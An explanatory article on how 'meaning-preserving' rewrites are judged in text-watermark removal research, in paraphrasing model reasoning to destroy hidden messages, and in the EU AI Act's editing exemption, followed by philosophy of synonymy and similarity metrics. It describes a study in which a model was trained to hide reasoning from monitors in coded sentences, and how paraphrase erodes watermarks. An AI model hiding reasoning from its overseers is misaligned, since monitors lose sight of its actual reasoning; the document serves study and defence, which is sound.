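# How "meaning-preserving" is measured in watermark removal, paraphrased reasoning and editing exemptions

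## Where text must change while its meaning stays the same

A meaning-preserving transformation changes a text's wording but not what it says, as judged by some stated test. Examples include paraphrase, translation and copy-editing. Three groups now base technical or legal decisions on this idea. Researchers who study watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in machine-written text, use it to decide whether someone has defeated a mark or only ruined the text that carried it. Safety researchers reword the reasoning that language models write down to destroy any message hidden in the wording, and they need the reasoning itself to stay the same. Lawmakers in the European Union require AI companies to mark machine-written text, but exempt light edits that don't change the meaning of a person's own writing.

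### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (often 50,000 or more) and draws one of them. Frequently several candidates would do. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider places in those choices so that a detector can later recognise it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known design, the green-list watermark. It works like this:

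1. Before the model draws a token, the software feeds the previous token into a hash, a function that turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number.
2. That number starts a random generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list takes a share γ of the vocabulary, for instance a quarter or a half.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. Where several tokens are about equally likely, the bonus tips the draw towards green. Where only one token fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", it changes almost nothing.
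4. The model draws its token, and the next position gets a fresh split.

Detection does not need the model. Anyone who knows the hash and the generator can rebuild the split at every position and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about γT times in T tokens. If the text contains G green tokens, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the distance between the count and its expected value, in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, a value that ordinary writing reaches about three times in 100,000. In their worked example a 36-token passage with γ = 0.25 should contain 9 green tokens by chance and in fact contained 28. The probability of that happening by luck is around 6 in 100 trillion. With γ at one half, the same threshold caught 98.4% of unedited 200-token passages. The misses came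 mostly from passages that left the model little freedom of wording, often because it was reciting memorised text.

A watermark detector has a false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it flags, and a detection rate, the share of marked texts it catches. Neither rate means much without the other, or without the length of the text. OpenAI began rolling out a watermark called textGrain in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, textGrain's detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, with substantially lower rates for mathematics. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Developers can check the false-positive rate directly by running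 the detector on unmarked text, as *TextSeal* (2026) did with a million Wikipedia passages.

Independent tests can find much lower detection rates. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that a green-list detector identified only 30% of texts carrying its own watermark, before anyone had edited them. Both this rate and the 98.4% apply to a particular model, kind of text and detector setting.

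Editing lowers them further. A replacement token is green only by chance, so the green count drifts back towards chance as more tokens are replaced. Each replacement also disrupts the signal in the tokens that follow, because each split depends on earlier tokens. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, work out the simplest case, in which an editor replaces each token independently with probability p and each split depends on the previous h tokens. The excess of green tokens is then multiplied by (1 − p)^(h+1). With h = 4, the setting that Google reported for its SynthID-Text watermark, replacing one token in ten leaves 59% of the signal. The journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports that measured detection of textGrain in 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% after they replaced 25%.

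A removal attack is an attempt to change watermarked text so that the detector misses the watermark but the text stays useful. Overwriting a passage with gibberish would defeat any detector, but nobody would count it as an attack, because it destroys the meaning that makes the text useful. *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (Corradetti, 2026) explains why paraphrasing works in general: a watermark occupies the choices that remain open once the meaning is fixed, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning and changes the wording erodes it.

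That picture is slightly idealised, because the software favours probable tokens, and probable alternatives need not be synonyms. Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, explained the method to 樊 using a sentence about today's weather in which "warm" and "cold" start out equally likely. The mark can therefore affect a text's meaning as well as its wording. A paraphraser (a person or model that rewrites a text in other words) is more constrained, because it must stay faithful to an existing text.

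### Reasoning that people read, and messages they cannot

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Models often do better at mathematics, logic and planning when they write out intermediate steps. A person or a second model can also monitor these steps for mistaken assumptions or signs that the first model is pursuing something its users did not ask for. Monitoring only helps if the text reflects the reasoning that leads to the answer.

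One way for it to fail is steganography, which hides information in text that looks ordinary to anyone without the key. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) demonstrated this on a small scale in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to give political answers that matched the user's views. The user's biography revealed those views only indirectly, through a birth year and a remark about the president elected when the user was a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year first. One version of the model could write this step down. Another learned to begin its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for a different election year. These openings looked like padding to a reader, but with them the model's answers matched the user's views more often, on average, than when it answered directly.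 A control model that used the same openings at random gained nothing, which indicates that the improvement came from the code rather than the extra words.

The researchers had deliberately taught the model this code, and in two of six training runs it did not learn to use it accurately. They also thought it unlikely that the models of 2023 hid reasoning this way without being taught to when solving mathematical problems. They worried about later models, whose training might reward correct answers and penalise some of the honest steps towards them.

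If a model hides a message in the exact wording of its reasoning, a second model can paraphrase the reasoning to remove the message while keeping the useful content. Roger and Greenblatt tested this defence in four steps. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer, a weaker model paraphrases the answer, a decoder tries to recover the bits, and a judge compares the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing. Two of their hiding schemes adapted the green-list watermark, with the message in place of the key. Watermark research treats the same kind of rewording as an attack, and the mathematics of what it destroys is largely the same in both settings.

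### Marking, and why a law would spare light edits

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI systems to mark their output with a machine-readable sign that it was generated or manipulated by AI. Systems already on the market before that date have been covered since 2 December. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Marking is meant to let readers, platforms and investigators find out where a text came from.

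An image file can carry a signed label in its metadata, but text loses any such label when people copy it from one window to another, so companies have turned to watermarks. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, signatories should watermark free-form texts longer than 200 tokens. A watermark in a text of about that length is often too weak to detect. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, a detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked 200-token texts after one token in ten was replaced, and about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

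An editing exemption frees light edits from marking or disclosure when they do not substantially change the content or its meaning. The EU's version covers assistance with standard editing. The argument for such exemptions is that marking is meant to tell readers whether content came from AI. If a person writes a letter and asks a model to fix the commas, the content still came from the person, and an AI mark would mislead readers about its origin.

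Stan (2026) notes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the Commission's example of exempt editing is grammar correction, but Anthropic's Claude models mark corrected text anyway. The watermark acts whenever the model produces tokens, so it doesn't distinguish corrections from new text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a detected mark therefore indicates only that Claude may have processed the text, which someone else may have written.

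### The common form of the test

All three uses rely on the same test. Take a text x and a rewrite of it, T(x). A similarity measure S is a procedure that gives two texts a score for how close they are in meaning, and a threshold τ is the score at or above which people treat them as having the same meaning. The rewrite passes if

S(x, T(x)) ≥ τ.

If similarity is measured from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.8, a rewrite that scores 0.83 counts as preserving the meaning and one that scores 0.78 does not. Some authors measure distance instead of similarity. Corradetti accepts a chain of rewrites when the distance in meaning between the first text and the last stays below a fixed limit. Subtracting that distance from 1 gives a similarity score, which must then stay above a threshold.

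x and T stand for different things in each setting. In watermark research, x is machine-written text and T is whoever attacks the watermark. In the paraphrase defence, x is a model's reasoning and T is a second model that the researchers trust. Under the law's editing exemption, x is a person's own draft and T is the AI system, so the AI edits the text instead of writing the original.

Many studies don't state S or τ, and the laws with an editing exemption state neither. Roger and Greenblatt instructed their paraphraser to keep the semantic information intact, then checked how often GPT-4 preferred the paraphrased answer to a fixed reference answer. They asked that paraphrasing not "substantially" reduce quality but gave no numerical threshold. A preference score also doesn't measure whether the meaning stayed the same, since a paraphrase that corrects an error in the original would probably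 score higher despite changing the meaning. Delbianco and colleagues find no single statutory threshold for compliance with Article 50(2), and the European Commission refers companies to practical examples of what counts as standard editing.

Even when a paper publishes a similarity score, whether the rewrite counts as meaning-preserving depends on the threshold. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.68 after eight rounds of paraphrase and describes the quality of the text at that point as severely degraded. A study of removal attacks would exclude those rewrites if it set the threshold at 0.7 but include them at 0.6. The detector's own threshold is easier to justify, because anyone can calculate how often unmarked text will exceed z = 4 by chance. There is no comparable calculation for the similarity threshold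 τ, because no formula gives the score that two texts with different meanings should receive.

Each use has a second requirement besides passing the test, and a badly set threshold causes a different kind of harm in each.

| Use | Who claims that the meaning was preserved | What else the rewrite must do | If the test is too lenient | If the test is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark removal | The researcher who reports an attack | Lose the watermark | Ruined texts count as successful attacks, and providers may abandon a sound watermark | Real attacks go uncounted, and people who rely on the detector trust it too much |
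| Paraphrased reasoning | The safety team that runs the paraphraser | Lose the hidden signal | Altered reasoning passes as the original, so monitors misread it and users get worse answers | Only near-copies pass, hidden signals may survive in them, and the public bears the risk |
| Editing exemption | The company that provides the AI system | Qualify as standard editing | Substantial AI rewrites go unmarked, and readers take them for human work | Proofread human writing carries an AI mark, and its author has to explain it |

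In every row, the party claiming that meaning is preserved benefits from a lenient test, at least in the short run. The researcher gets a more impressive attack, the safety team gets a defence that seems to have no drawbacks, and the company avoids a duty to mark text. Most of the harm falls on others, though the safety team bears some of it, because a paraphraser that garbles reasoning will eventually worsen the results of the team's own model. Companies that mark everything also give up the benefit of the exemption. This does them little harm, but a student or employee whose own prose comes back with an AI mark may be accused of not having written it.

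Delbianco and colleagues handle the same asymmetry in watermark detection by setting a separate limit for each error. Their simulation allows the detector to wrongly attribute a watermark to 1% of unmarked texts and to wrongly rule one out in 10% of marked texts, because they consider false attribution more harmful. A similarity test has only one threshold, τ, so reducing one error increases the other, and who benefits from a higher τ depends on where the test is used. In the exemption, a high τ helps readers who want to know whether a machine wrote something, because more AI rewriting gets marked. In removal research it can hurt those same readers, because it disqualifies attacks that work and so makes the watermarks readers depend on look more robust than they are.

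## What it means for two texts to say the same thing

Choosing a similarity measure requires first deciding which kind of similarity matters, and ordinary speech is little help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structured Propositions* points out that if two people each say "I am hungry", a bystander may well report that they said the same thing. Yet each was talking about themselves, so one could be wrong while the other is right.

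At least four notions of sameness are in use: equal truth conditions; approximate paraphrase; sameness of content, style, tone and intent; and sameness of use. The five rewrites below show how these notions differ. The original sentence, from an imaginary loan file, is "The applicant works full-time and has annual expenses of $18,742."

- A: "Annual expenses of $18,742 are reported by the applicant, who works full-time."
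- B: "The applicant works full-time and has monthly expenses of $18,742."
- C: "The applicant works full-time and has considerable expenses."
- D: "Le demandeur travaille à temps plein et a des dépenses annuelles de 18 742 $."
- E: "The applicant works full-time, yet has annual expenses of a mere $18,742."

### Equal truth conditions

Two texts have the same truth conditions if they are true in exactly the same possible situations, which philosophers call possible worlds. Let W(x) be the set of worlds in which text x is true. Then x entails y if every world in W(x) is also in W(y), and x and y are equivalent if each entails the other, so that W(x) = W(y). *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) describes paraphrase as entailment in both directions and allows background knowledge among the premises.

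The French translation passes. B fails because $18,742 a month is $224,904 a year, so B and the original cannot both be true. C fails because it would also be true of someone who spends $60,000. E passes, on the usual view that "yet" and "mere" express the writer's attitude and don't affect whether the sentence is true. If E read "supposedly works full-time", it would fail because it would no longer assert that the applicant has the job.

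A looks like the original in the passive voice, but it also replaces "has" with "reports". Applicants can report a wrong figure, or spend money and report nothing, so neither sentence strictly entails the other. With background assumptions, A entails the original if reported figures are correct, and the original entails A if applicants report whatever they spend. As the *Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* notes, an assumption that works in one direction yields entailment only in that direction.

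This test can't distinguish between sentences that are true in every possible world. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" have the same truth conditions, and so do all the true sentences of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) gives this as a main reason why many philosophers stopped identifying what a sentence says with a set of worlds. When applied to paraphrased reasoning, the test would let a paraphraser replace every step of a correct proof with "1 = 1" and count the meaning as preserved.

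Salmon's *Synonymy* sets out several stricter criteria proposed by the logician Alonzo Church. On the strictest, even "Romeo loves Juliet" and "Juliet is loved by Romeo" are not synonymous. Salmon argues for fine distinctions because people can believe one necessary truth without believing them all. Timothy Williamson, whom he criticises, prefers the coarse view for its simplicity and would explain such cases in terms of the sentences instead of their contents. Very fine distinctions also cause problems. *The structure of propositions and cross-linguistic syntactic variability* considers a theory on which a sentence's content mirrors its grammar. Greek requires an article before a name, so on that theory someone who speaks only Greek could not believe what "Dara swims" means in English. The paper reasonably treats this as an objection to the theory, since the same reasoning could disqualify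 ordinary translations like D.

### Approximate paraphrase

Linguists usually don't require paraphrases to have the same truth conditions. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) define quasi-paraphrases as sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. They deliberately ignore the speaker's evaluation, the connotations of words, and modality, such as the difference between "seats" and "might seat". So a sentence saying that a school's buses "seat" 40 students and one saying that they "cram in" 40 students count as paraphrases.

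"What Is a Paraphrase?" lists 25 kinds of change that produce pairs of texts with approximately the same meaning. Some barely alter the meaning, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Others alter it more. For example, "At least 23 U.S. soldiers were killed" may become "About 25 U.S. soldiers were killed", and "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" may become "Google bought YouTube".

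To check the list, Bhagat and Hovy gave two annotators ten sentence pairs for nearly every kind of change and asked whether each pair was a paraphrase. The annotators accepted 95% of the approximate numbers, 85% of the changes between active and passive, and 80% of the swaps between a general and a specific term. They accepted 70% of the implications like the Google example, and 30% of the pairs that swapped a device for the person using it, as in "the plane took off" for "the pilot took off". Each percentage is based on 20 judgments, so small differences mean little. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.66.

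A passes this test because the figure in most loan files comes from the applicant's report anyway. E passes for the same reason as "cram in". D passes if the definition extends across languages, as many researchers treat it in practice. For example, *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used collection of 50 million paraphrase pairs made by machine translation.

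B fails although it changes only one word. Overlap in wording is a poor guide to whether two texts say the same thing, as Wahle (2025) illustrates in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice, whereas "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" give the same advice with no words in common.

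C is a borderline case. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) includes replacing specific terms with general ones, and exact terms with approximate ones, among changes that keep approximately the same meaning. "About $19,000" would easily qualify. "Considerable" omits the amount and adds an opinion about its size, and people in some places would not call $18,742 a year, or roughly $1,560 a month, considerable.

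Gohsen and colleagues sorted 25 paraphrasing tasks into those that require exactly the same meaning and those that require only a similar one. They put copy-editing, watermarking and steganography in the exact group. Their own examples suggest that paraphrases meant to keep exactly the same meaning don't always do so. One simplification turns "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" into "He lived in London. He was a teacher." The rewrite omits that the teaching was practical and that it was his main occupation. Another example, meant to make a sentence about the lungs more coherent, adds that the blood collected its carbon dioxide from cells.

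### Style, tone and intent as well as content

Gohsen and colleagues treat style, including emotion, humour, politeness and formality, as separate from content. By their definition, a tweet rewritten in Shakespearean English can keep its meaning. People whose own writing is being rewritten may want a stricter standard that also preserves its manner and purpose. Legal wording such as "meaning, style or intent" points to this stricter standard.

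E fails this test because the original records two facts, while E could make the reader wonder how anyone with a full-time job spends so little, or whether the figure was given honestly. B and C already fail on content. D passes if the translator has kept the flat tone of a form. A is doubtful because it puts the money before the person, and "reported" lets the writer avoid vouching for the figure. An author who is protective of her prose might reject A, but a bank probably wouldn't notice the difference.

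Intent is harder to test than tone because the text is only evidence of what the writer intended. A loan reviewer might write E to warn a colleague or as a joke. Anyone who compares two texts without access to their authors can check only what a reader would infer about intent.

### Sameness of use

Two texts are the same in use if a given reader making a given decision would act the same on either. Suppose a loan officer approves full-time workers whose annual expenses are below $20,000. The officer would approve the loan after reading the original or A, and also after reading D if they know French. They would refuse it after reading B, and could not apply the rule to C. E satisfies the rule, though an officer with some discretion might ask for bank statements first.

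The results depend on the reader. A clerk who sorts files only by whether the applicant has a full-time job would put B in the same pile as the original, along with A, C and E.

*Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) avoids choosing a purpose by covering every purpose at once. It uses Blackwell equivalence, under which two sources of information are equivalent if a reader can achieve the same lowest expected loss with either one in every decision problem with bounded losses. The paper rules out shared vocabulary, or a matching label from a language model, as a substitute. In one of its examples, swapping the two halves of the clinical note "temperature 39 C; oxygen falling" may leave the record the same, although a language model can assign different probabilities to what comes next.

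The definition assumes a reader who makes the best possible use of the information, and people often don't. "You have 40% chances of succeeding" and "You have 60% chances of failing" are true in the same situations. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), psychological studies of framing show that people considering a job application are more inclined to expect a good outcome, and so more likely to apply, when they get the first version. Texts that are true in the same situations can therefore differ in how people use them. Even an ideal reader might treat E differently from the original, because a sceptical tone is evidence of what the reviewer thinks.

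*Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* also offers a condition that is easier to check, which requires a fixed procedure to recover the same structured record from both texts. A loan record might have fields for employment, amount and period. D and E would yield the same entries as the original, B would yield the wrong period, and C would leave the amount blank. A would match only if the record did not distinguish between reported and verified figures.

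| Rewrite | Equal truth conditions | Approximate paraphrase | Same style, tone and intent | Same use for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "reported" | No, unless reports are accurate and complete | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| B, "monthly" | No | No | No | No |
| C, "considerable" | No | Borderline | No | No |
| D, French | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tone stays neutral | Yes, if the officer reads French |
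| E, sceptical | Yes | Yes | No | Yes under the fixed rule, perhaps not with discretion |

### Chains of acceptable rewrites

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. Equality of truth conditions is transitive, and so is sameness of use as long as the reader and the decision stay fixed, but approximate paraphrase is not. In Bhagat and Hovy's chain "Chris is slim", "Chris is slender", "Chris is skinny", each step is plausible, but the first sentence is a compliment and the last is closer to a criticism.

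Small changes to a number can each be acceptable in a paraphrase but add up to a large one. Bhagat and Hovy allow 23 to be replaced with 25, an increase of about 9%. Nine increases of the same percentage would turn $18,742 into about $39,700.

Under any threshold below a perfect score, small changes in meaning can add up over repeated rewrites. Suppose each rewrite lies within a distance ε of the previous version and, as on a map, a direct route is never longer than a detour. After n rewrites, the last text is only guaranteed to lie within nε of the first. If distance is one minus similarity, a similarity threshold of 0.8 makes ε 0.2. Three acceptable rewrites could then bring the similarity to the original down to 0.4, and five could bring it down to 0.

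That is the worst case, since later changes can also undo earlier ones. But *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, reports that small shifts in meaning accumulate under repeated paraphrasing. Comparing each version with the original instead of the previous version fixes this, and Corradetti's limit on the distance between the first and last text makes that comparison.

### Sameness in one direction

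Entailment, unlike equivalence, can hold in only one direction. A text entails a faithful summary of it, but the summary does not entail the text. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the sick dog could be a poodle. Wahle still treats the pair as approximately equivalent in many settings, because the listener usually knows which dog the speaker owns. Whether "dog" can safely replace "chihuahua" also depends on the sentence. Wahle notes that someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love dogs in general, so the same substitution in "I dislike chihuahuas" would attribute to the speaker a claim they never made.

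Some definitions of paraphrase include these one-way cases. *Reluctant Paraphrase* requires only that one sentence be true in every possible world where the other is. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a continuum from identity to entailment. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) presents a method for combining several responses from a language model. Its prompt tells an LLM judge (a language model that compares or rates texts) to call two texts equivalent if the information in one is a subset of the information in the other, and to ignore tone, connotation and emphasis.

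That is sensible for finding where answers disagree, since a shorter answer doesn't contradict a longer one, but it causes problems as a general test of sameness. The information in "The applicant works full-time" is a subset of the information in both the original loan sentence and "The applicant works full-time and has annual expenses of $90,000". Under the subset rule, the short sentence is equivalent to both, although the two longer sentences contradict each other, so two steps are enough to get from one figure to an incompatible one.

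*Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) defines a task in which a paraphrasing system is given a sentence and the entailment relation its output must have to that sentence. The direction of entailment shows whether a paraphrase has lost or gained content. The paraphraser has left something out if the rewrite follows from the original but not the reverse, and has added a claim if only the original follows from the rewrite. A symmetric similarity score cannot distinguish these errors, because it stays the same when the two texts trade places.

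### Whether any rewrite preserves everything

In 1949 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he wanted to define sameness of meaning by what words apply to. "Centaur" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing, so this definition alone would give them the same meaning. Goodman therefore also compared longer phrases containing the words. "Centaur picture" and "unicorn picture" apply to different pictures, so "centaur" and "unicorn" differ in meaning. But this test also separates "bachelor" from "unmarried man", because the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description. Anyone can construct such a phrase for any pair of terms, so Goodman concluded that terms can only be more or less alike in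 meaning.

Every rewrite changes something, such as word order, rhythm or emphasis, and any of these can matter to somebody. A watermark detector responds only to the choice of tokens, and the decoder of a hidden message may also depend on the exact wording. If a rewrite preserved meaning only when every possible user, including detectors and decoders, could use it just as they used the original, no successful removal attack could preserve meaning. Researchers therefore have to leave some users out, and they should say who remains and what those people want the text for. Bhagat and Hovy reach a related conclusion from their 25 kinds of change. They think the usefulness of a paraphrase probably depends on the application, and they suggest separate lists of allowable changes for different applications.

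The best reply is that every rewrite changes something, but not every change is a change of meaning. *In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) provides the main support for this reply. It responds to W. V. Quine, who doubted that anyone had made adequate sense of synonymy. Grice and Strawson argued that if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, then two sentences are synonymous when every true answer for one is also a true answer for the other. Anyone who rejects synonymy as senseless must therefore give up the idea that sentences have meanings at all. The clerk who sorts loan files by employment would act the same on the original and on B, but she would say that the difference doesn't matter for her job, not that they mean the same. So people can recognise a change of meaning even when it is irrelevant to their purpose.

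Poetry may be the hardest kind of text to reword. In *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, Currie and Frascaroli (2021) accept that no paraphrase can express everything a poem means, but they doubt that a poem contains some meaning that no paraphrase could express. Their example is a line by T. S. Eliot in which three white leopards sit under a juniper tree. A paraphrase can specify that there were exactly three leopards and that they sat above ground. But each clarification suggests, as the poem does not, that the point was in question, so a paraphrase that spelled out everything would distort the line. Any one element can still be expressed in other words. For more ordinary texts, this means that a writer who names what must survive, such as the amount in a loan file, can usually preserve it.

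The reply works well for B and D, which most people would judge the same way without knowing who will read the file, but less well for A, C and E. Grice and Strawson themselves don't claim that their definition clarifies anything, and Bhagat and Hovy's annotators agreed well above chance but far from perfectly. In these disputed cases, "meaning-preserving" is too vague without a specified reader and purpose. A is harmless in a summary for a loan officer but could be a serious change in a fraud trial, where the case may depend on whether the applicant had those expenses or only reported them.

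## The measures of sameness of meaning and how they fail

Having a person compare every rewrite with its original is impractical for most studies, so researchers mostly rely on similarity measures that a computer can run. Some count shared words. Others compare numerical summaries of the two texts, test whether each text follows from the other, or check what a reader can do with them. None of them measures meaning directly, and they approximate different notions of sameness.

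### Shared word sequences

The oldest measures still in common use count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, a score for machine translation, compares a new text with a reference text. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of the new text's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for word pairs, and so on up to runs of four. The brevity penalty BP lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference, because such a text could otherwise score well with only a few phrases that are likely to match. *ROUGE* (2004) describes a package of similar measures for summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-N, divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the reference, so it measures how much of the reference's wording the new text keeps.

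The sentence from the loan file, "The applicant works full-time and has annual expenses of $18,742", has ten words and therefore nine pairs of adjacent words: *the applicant, applicant works, works full-time, full-time and, and has, has annual, annual expenses, expenses of, of $18,742*. Rewrite B replaces "annual" with "monthly", which leaves seven of the pairs intact, so its ROUGE-2 score is 7/9, or 0.78. Rewrite A, the passive version that most readers would accept as faithful, keeps only five (*annual expenses, expenses of, of $18,742, the applicant* and *works full-time*) and scores 5/9, or 0.56.

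BLEU widens the gap, because it also counts longer runs. For B the four shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and for A they are 8/12, 5/11, 2/10 and 1/9. The same calculation for all five rewrites, ignoring capitals and punctuation, gives:

| Rewrite | Change | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passive, "reported" | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| B | "Monthly" for "annual" | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
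| C | "Considerable" for the amount | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| D | French translation | 0 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Sceptical tone | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

B is the only rewrite that contradicts the original, and it has the highest score in both columns. A threshold of 0.7 on ROUGE-2 would accept B and reject every other rewrite.

Changing a single word can reverse a claim or change a unit, while a paraphrase usually changes many words. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that word-based measures miss paraphrases and under-penalise changes of meaning that keep the words. Missed paraphrases are especially easy to see in short answers. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), "Poland" and "The early Polish state" are both correct answers to the same question, yet their word-overlap score is zero.

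N-gram overlap approximates sameness of wording, which is not one of the four notions of sameness of meaning. It can be useful for comparing two translation systems over thousands of sentences, where many of the errors average out, but it is a poor way to decide whether one rewrite changed something important.

### Embeddings of tokens and sentences

An embedding is a list of numbers with which a neural network represents a token or a text. Training places items that occur in similar contexts close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine,

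cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

BERTScore applies this token by token. Following the formulas in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the procedure is:

1. A language model called BERT computes an embedding for every token in both texts, taking the surrounding words into account.
2. The software calculates the cosine between each token in one text and each token in the other, and keeps the best match for every token.
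3. It averages the best matches over the original's tokens to get R, and over the rewrite's tokens to get P.
4. The score is 2PR / (P + R).

This procedure can match synonyms, which makes it better than counting words. But because it averages across words, a small error still barely lowers the score. If nine of the ten words in B matched the original perfectly and "monthly" matched nothing, the score would be 0.9. In practice "monthly" and "annual" occur in similar contexts, so their match would probably be well above zero, and the score would be higher than 0.9.

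Sentence embeddings use one vector for a whole text. Watermark researchers often use a model known as P-SP, which Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues (2021), in *Paraphrastic Representations at Scale*, trained on 25.85 million pairs of English paraphrases. The model splits a sentence into subwords (words or parts of words), looks up a fixed embedding e for each, and averages them:

g(x) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n, and S(x, y) = cos(g(x), g(y)).

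The training pushes each sentence to be closer to its paraphrase than to the most similar unrelated sentence in the batch, by a margin of 0.4.

P-SP compares averages of subword embeddings, so it ignores word order. "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" contain the same subwords and get a perfect score of 1. Small edits also affect the score less in longer texts. Replacing one subword in n moves the average by 1/n of the difference between the old and new embeddings, so reversing one instruction in a 200-token passage barely changes the score.

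P-SP is fast enough to score tens of millions of sentences on ordinary processors, and in Wieting and colleagues' tests it agreed with human similarity ratings better than several larger models did. Its correlation with those ratings averaged 74.6, where 100 is perfect, compared with 70.9 for Sentence-BERT, a well-known alternative. But the ratings run from 0, for sentences on different topics, to 5, for completely equivalent ones, so a model can correlate well with them by distinguishing topics, even if it often confuses a paraphrase with a contradiction.

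Both kinds of embedding measure therefore come closest to measuring approximate paraphrase, though topic and wording also affect their scores a good deal. They are nearly useless for checking whether two texts have the same truth conditions, which a single "not" can change.

### Entailment and questions

A natural language inference model, or NLI model, estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Running it in both directions gives a test of equivalence. A simple score is the lower of the two probabilities:

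S(x, y) = min(P(x entails y), P(y entails x)).

Of the automatic measures, this one comes closest to testing whether two texts are true under the same conditions, though the model also relies on background assumptions it learned in training. The two separate probabilities also show the direction of an error, such as the detail missing from C.

How well an NLI model detects changes in meaning depends on the edits. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) used one to filter pairs of original and deliberately altered sentences, keeping only those that the model classed as contradictions with over 90% confidence. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining pairs and agreed in 98–100% of cases that the meaning differed. This is strong evidence that the filter was right about the pairs it kept, but the check didn't measure how many real changes the filter discarded, which would also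 matter to a safety team or a regulator.

Question answering compares two texts one question at a time instead of judging each as a whole. A person or model writes questions about the original, answers them from each text separately, and reports the share of answers that agree. For the loan sentence, "What are the applicant's annual expenses?" yields $18,742 from A and $224,904 from B. A question about employment would not expose the error. Some questions must also be written about the rewrite, because questions about the original alone can't reveal claims the rewrite added.

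This measure approximates sameness of use for someone who would ask those questions. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of why the use matters. A Danish translation of a school mathematics problem changed 2 miles to 3 kilometres. Two miles is about 3.2 kilometres, so the change would be harmless in a travel story, but the translated problem no longer matches its answer key. In a Danish law question, a 200-acre tract became 200 hectares halfway through, making it about two and a half times as large.

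The remaining difficulty is deciding when two answers agree. *REMem* (2026) checked three ways of doing this against human verdicts on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.42 for a BLEU score on single words, 0.55 for another word-overlap score, and 0.83 for an LLM judge.

### Language models and people as judges

An LLM judge receives both texts and an instruction. In *PTEB* (2025), the judge rates each pair from 0.0 to 5.0, with the top band reserved for "essentially the same meaning". What counts as the same meaning depends on the prompt. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* told its judge to ignore tone. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), which audits translations of Pali scripture, applies a version of sameness of use, in which the judges class an error as major if someone relying on the translation would be materially misled.

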